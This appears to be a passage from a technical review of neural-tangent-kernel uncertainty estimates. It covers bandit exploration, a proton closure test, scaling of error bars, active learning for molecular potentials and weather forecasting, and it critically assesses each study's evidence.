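where r holds the residuals, S is the prior covariance of the labels and n is their number. Take the two inputs 60° apart, with noise-free labels and the NTK of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network. The labels (1, 1) are quite probable under this prior and give c = 0.34. The much less probable labels (3, −3) give c = 8.5, so the error bars are five times as wide. But a single factor stretches all the error bars together. It can't widen them only in the region where the function behaves unexpectedly.

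Even when the kernel is computed at trained weights, new labels don't change the width of the error bars, so LUMA detects unfamiliar tasks from the likelihood instead.

### Exploration set by kernel theory

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly sees a description of a situation, chooses one of several actions, and observes the reward for that action only. A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

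predicted reward + γ × standard deviation

so a larger γ means more exploration of uncertain actions. The measure of failure is cumulative regret.

Wenger and colleagues ran this rule on standard problems built from classification datasets. For the standard deviations, they used the empirical NTK at the trained weights, as in the linearised Laplace approximation. They compared four constant values of γ, from 0.01 to 10, with a formula for γ from earlier NTK theory that guarantees near-optimal regret if the network is wide enough. They also tried fixing γ at 1 and choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood.

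The formula from NTK theory ranked just above random choice and often did no better. Networks of width 100 and 1,024 showed no visible difference. Even with three layers, the formula's γ quickly became so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time. The best constant was 0.01, which nobody could have known in advance, but choosing the prior precision by marginal likelihood gave nearly the same regret.

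The problem seems to be the scale of the uncertainty, since the same kernel worked well with a different multiplier. Linearisation matters indirectly, because the formula relies on guarantees that hold in the kernel regime, and these networks are probably too narrow to be in it. Much wider networks failed the Jacobian test in the same paper. However, 0.01 was also the smallest constant tried, and the comparison had no policy with γ = 0, so the experiment is better evidence that too much exploration hurts than that these error bars were useful.

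### A closure test with a known truth

Particle physicists check their methods with closure tests. They generate artificial data from a known function, add realistic noise, and see whether the fitted function and its error bars agree with the known one. Three Cambridge researchers ran a closure test for a function describing the proton, using the empirical NTK as a prior, in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (November 2026).

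The function is xT₃(x), where x is the fraction of the proton's momentum that a quark carries and T₃ is the difference between the up and down quark distributions, including antiquarks. The artificial data use the 248 measurement settings and the error covariance of a real experiment, BCDMS, and constrain the function between about x = 0.07 and x = 0.75.

No measurement observes the function directly. Each one is a weighted sum of its values at 50 grid points, with weights W that come from particle theory. The sum is linear, so conditioning is still exact. If m is the prior mean on the grid, Θ̂ the empirical NTK matrix there and C the noise covariance, the posterior mean is

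m + Θ̂Wᵀ(WΘ̂Wᵀ + C)⁻¹(y − Wm)

The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The researchers multiplied its output by x^α(1 − x)^β to give the function the expected behaviour near x = 0 and x = 1. They took the prior mean and kernel from the network before training, after 100 passes through the data, and after 5,000 passes.

Before training, the prediction fell well short of the function's peak. After 100 passes it was much better. The remaining passes improved it only slightly within the data range and narrowed the error bars outside that range.

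To test the error bars, the researchers computed a normalised bias. They divided the deviation from the truth along each main direction of variation in the predicted covariance by the predicted standard deviation in that direction, then took the root mean square. A value near 1 is ideal, and one above 1 means the error bars are too narrow. The table also gives the range that would contain 95% of results if the uncertainty were right. This range is wide because the predicted covariances have only 4 to 19 main directions. The last column gives the same calculation without the correlations between predictions.

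| Method | Normalised bias | Expected range | Ignoring correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK before training | 9.51 | 0.35–1.67 | 7.86 |
| Empirical NTK after 5,000 passes | 0.67 | 0.68–1.31 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process, squared exponential kernel | 1.08 | 0.35–1.67 | 0.38 |
| Network ensemble, same noisy labels | 2.84 | 0.59–1.41 | 3.13 |
| Network ensemble, fresh noise for each network | 0.74 | 0.49–1.51 | 0.59 |

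The error bars were about nine times too narrow with the kernel from the untrained network, and slightly too wide with the kernel from the trained network. The data, noise model and exact formulas were the same at every stage, which suggests that the choice of linearisation point caused the difference. The scale of the kernel may also have contributed, because it changes during training and nobody tuned it.

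The ensemble that shared one set of noisy labels failed because its spread left out data variability, and giving each network fresh noise corrected this. The error bars also depended on the noise model. They were narrowest for networks trained on the plain squared error, which ignores the experimental covariance. They were very wide for networks that learned a separate variance for each data point, because those networks absorbed the noise but couldn't represent its correlations.

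The last column shows that correlations matter as well as widths. Suppose two predictions each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both are too high by 1, the normalised bias is 0.73. If one is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, it is 3.16, because opposite errors are very unlikely under the model. Ignoring the correlation gives 1 in both cases. For the squared exponential kernel, ignoring correlations made well-sized error bars look almost three times too wide.

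To test predictions outside the data range, the researchers used artificial data for another experiment, HERA, which reached smaller x. They replaced only the T₃ part of the true prediction with each method's version and measured how much worse the fit became, in units of its expected random variation. On one set of 159 measurements, the NTK from the untrained network worsened the fit by 5.0 units, or 2.4 after allowing for its own uncertainty. The trained NTK worsened it by 0.5 units, and the squared exponential kernel made almost no difference. On a second set of 254 measurements, no method changed the fit by more than 0.25 units. T₃ contributes little to these measurements, so the test could detect only large errors.

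The error bars at small x depended heavily on the assumed exponent α. Network ensembles with α = 0.5 and α = 1 agreed within the data range, but their predictions and error bars differed substantially below x = 0.07. For the Gaussian processes with standard kernels, the factor x^α forced the error bars to shrink to zero as x approached zero, and they did not contain the true values. Rescaling the prior would not fix this, because the failure came from the prior's form.

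The trained NTK also uses the labels twice, but this affects the error bars only through the kernel. The test used one noisy dataset and one network, and the empirical NTK varies with the random starting weights. The test can rule out a large underestimate of the uncertainty, but it can't show that the error bars are right.

### How the error bars shrink with more data

The closure test used a fixed amount of data. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, studied how uncertainty changes as the training set grows. For the linearised Laplace approximation with prior precision λ, suppose each example adds an amount h to the precision along some direction in weight space. After n examples, the variance along it is

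1/(λ + nh)

With λ = 1 and h = 0.1, the variance is 0.91 after one example, 0.50 after 10, 0.091 after 100 and 0.0099 after 1,000. It stays near the prior value at first, then falls in proportion to 1/n.

Rosso and colleagues checked this with networks of 50 hidden neurons on a two-class problem with 5 to 500 training points. They tried prior precisions from 0.001 to 1 and used the full covariance matrix. The average variance approached the 1/n rate for every prior. These networks have only a few hundred weights, fewer than the 500 points in the largest dataset, so the experiment doesn't show when the 1/n rate would begin in a network with millions of weights.

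Other methods didn't follow a common rate. With dropout, ensembles and sampling on image classifiers, the uncertainty usually followed a power law, but the exponent varied with the architecture and training method. In one case, where dropout was combined with an optimiser that seeks flat minima, uncertainty about the function grew with more data.

When Rosso and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to the adapters of the language model Phi-2, the uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to the huge amount of pretraining data. Another explanation consistent with the formula is that the prior still dominated in most directions.

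The 1/n rate for the variance is correct for a model that is linear in its weights and contains the true function, but it is a problem if the real errors fall more slowly. When the data grow a hundredfold, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 10. If the typical error falls only by a factor of 4, an error that was one standard deviation becomes 2.5 standard deviations. Changing the prior scale can't fix this, because with enough data the results are the same for every prior. The fault would lie in the linearisation, which treats the features as fixed and correct, or in the likelihood. Edeling and Coveney change the likelihood's weight by dividing the data's contribution by the number of training points.

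### Choosing which molecules to label

Neural network potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, and the derivatives of the energy give the forces. The labels come from quantum-mechanical calculations that take a lot of computation, so it helps to choose carefully which configurations to label. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *AdaptNTK*, take the gradient of the predicted energy with respect to all the weights, compress it by random projection, and use the posterior variance of the resulting Gaussian process as the uncertainty U(x).

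Because the variance doesn't depend on labels, they can update it as soon as they select a configuration x′ (an arrangement of atoms), before calculating its energy:

new U(x) = U(x) − U(x,x′)²/(λ + U(x′))

Here U(x,x′) is the posterior covariance and λ acts as the noise variance. With the ReLU kernel from earlier and λ = 0.5, every candidate starts with a variance of 2. Selecting one lowers the variance of an exact duplicate to 0.4, but that of an input 60° away only to 1.645. The next choice therefore avoids near-duplicates without any retraining.

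The test compared the uncertainties with force errors on held-out configurations of small molecules. The "selective error" in the table measures the error that remains as one discards the most uncertain predictions. A perfect ordering of the predictions and a random one set its scale.

| Method | Rank correlation with error | Selective error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK | 0.683 | 0.312 | 0.0125 |
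| Ensemble of 3 networks | 0.642 | 0.310 | 0.0153 |
| Dropout | 0.348 | 0.633 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian fitted to the training path (SWAG) | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.0476 |
| Network that predicts its own uncertainty | 0.302 | 0.735 | 0.0238 |

The NTK had the best rank correlation and dropout had the lowest calibration error. The ensemble had the lowest selective error, but its lead was far smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Ananth and Yue rescaled all the uncertainties against real errors before measuring calibration, so the calibration errors are weak evidence about the original prior scale. The raw scale was very unlikely to be right, since the variance is for energies and the errors are in forces.

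The larger gains came from choosing which data to label. On Transition-1X, a dataset of chemical reactions, the method reached a force error of about 4 kcal/mol/Å with around 450 labels, while selection by the ensemble needed nearly 1,000. With 1,000 labels, the method's error was about 1 and the ensemble's was about 4. Most of this advantage came from the updates. When Ananth and Yue scored the candidates only once per batch of 50, the error was about 3 instead of 1.2. The whole procedure took 2,423 seconds, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble.

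The comparison omitted methods that choose diverse configurations, which also avoid near-duplicates, so it is unclear how much the NTK adds beyond a simpler diversity rule. The tests also covered only molecules in the gas phase.

### Error bars for extreme weather

Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, added error bars to four existing weather models without retraining them. They used the last-layer kernel, not the full NTK, and tested it on forecasts from 100 dates in 2021 that preceded floods, storms and other disasters. To reduce the computation, they kept only a few components of the features, using either singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variance or independent component analysis to find statistically independent signals.

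The raw error bars were much too narrow. Nominal 90% intervals typically contained the true value much less often than that, for example 50% of the time. The prior scale is one likely cause, and another is that a last-layer kernel leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers. Miñoza and colleagues multiplied the error bars by a separate factor for each variable and forecast time, which brought temperature coverage to 89–91%. Such a correction can fix the average coverage of almost any method, so the improvement is weak evidence for the kernel.

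A stronger test compares the kernel method with split conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set one interval width per variable. The kernel method gave smaller uncertainties in 81% of the valid comparisons. For day-ahead temperature forecasts from AIFS, a European model, the uncertainty was 1.98 K with the kernel method and 2.86 K with split conformal prediction, and coverage was about 90% for both.

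The comparison is fair only if both figures measure the same thing. The kernel's figure is a standard deviation, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side. Conformal prediction normally produces that half-width directly. If 2.86 K is a half-width, the kernel's half-width is 3.26 K, so its intervals are wider. Reporting the same interval as a standard deviation instead of a half-width would make the figure 39% smaller, which is close to the 31–37% advantage reported in the paper's main examples.

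One clear advantage of the kernel method is that its error bars vary between forecasts, unlike the conformal ones. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 to 0.33 for AIFS and weaker but still positive for the other models.

Several failures came from the computation. With Nvidia's FourCastNetV2, keeping 100 components subtracted 92% of the prior variance, which left little to distinguish a cyclone from ordinary weather. Keeping 10 or fewer subtracted less than 15%. The noise estimate contributes to this problem because it comes from the discarded components, so it approaches zero when they contain almost no variance.

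With Microsoft's Aurora, singular value decomposition gave 58% coverage even after rescaling, and independent component analysis gave 90%. The results for Huawei's Pangu-Weather were numerically unstable, with standard deviations in the tens of thousands, and Miñoza and colleagues left that model out of the table comparing the kernel with conformal prediction.
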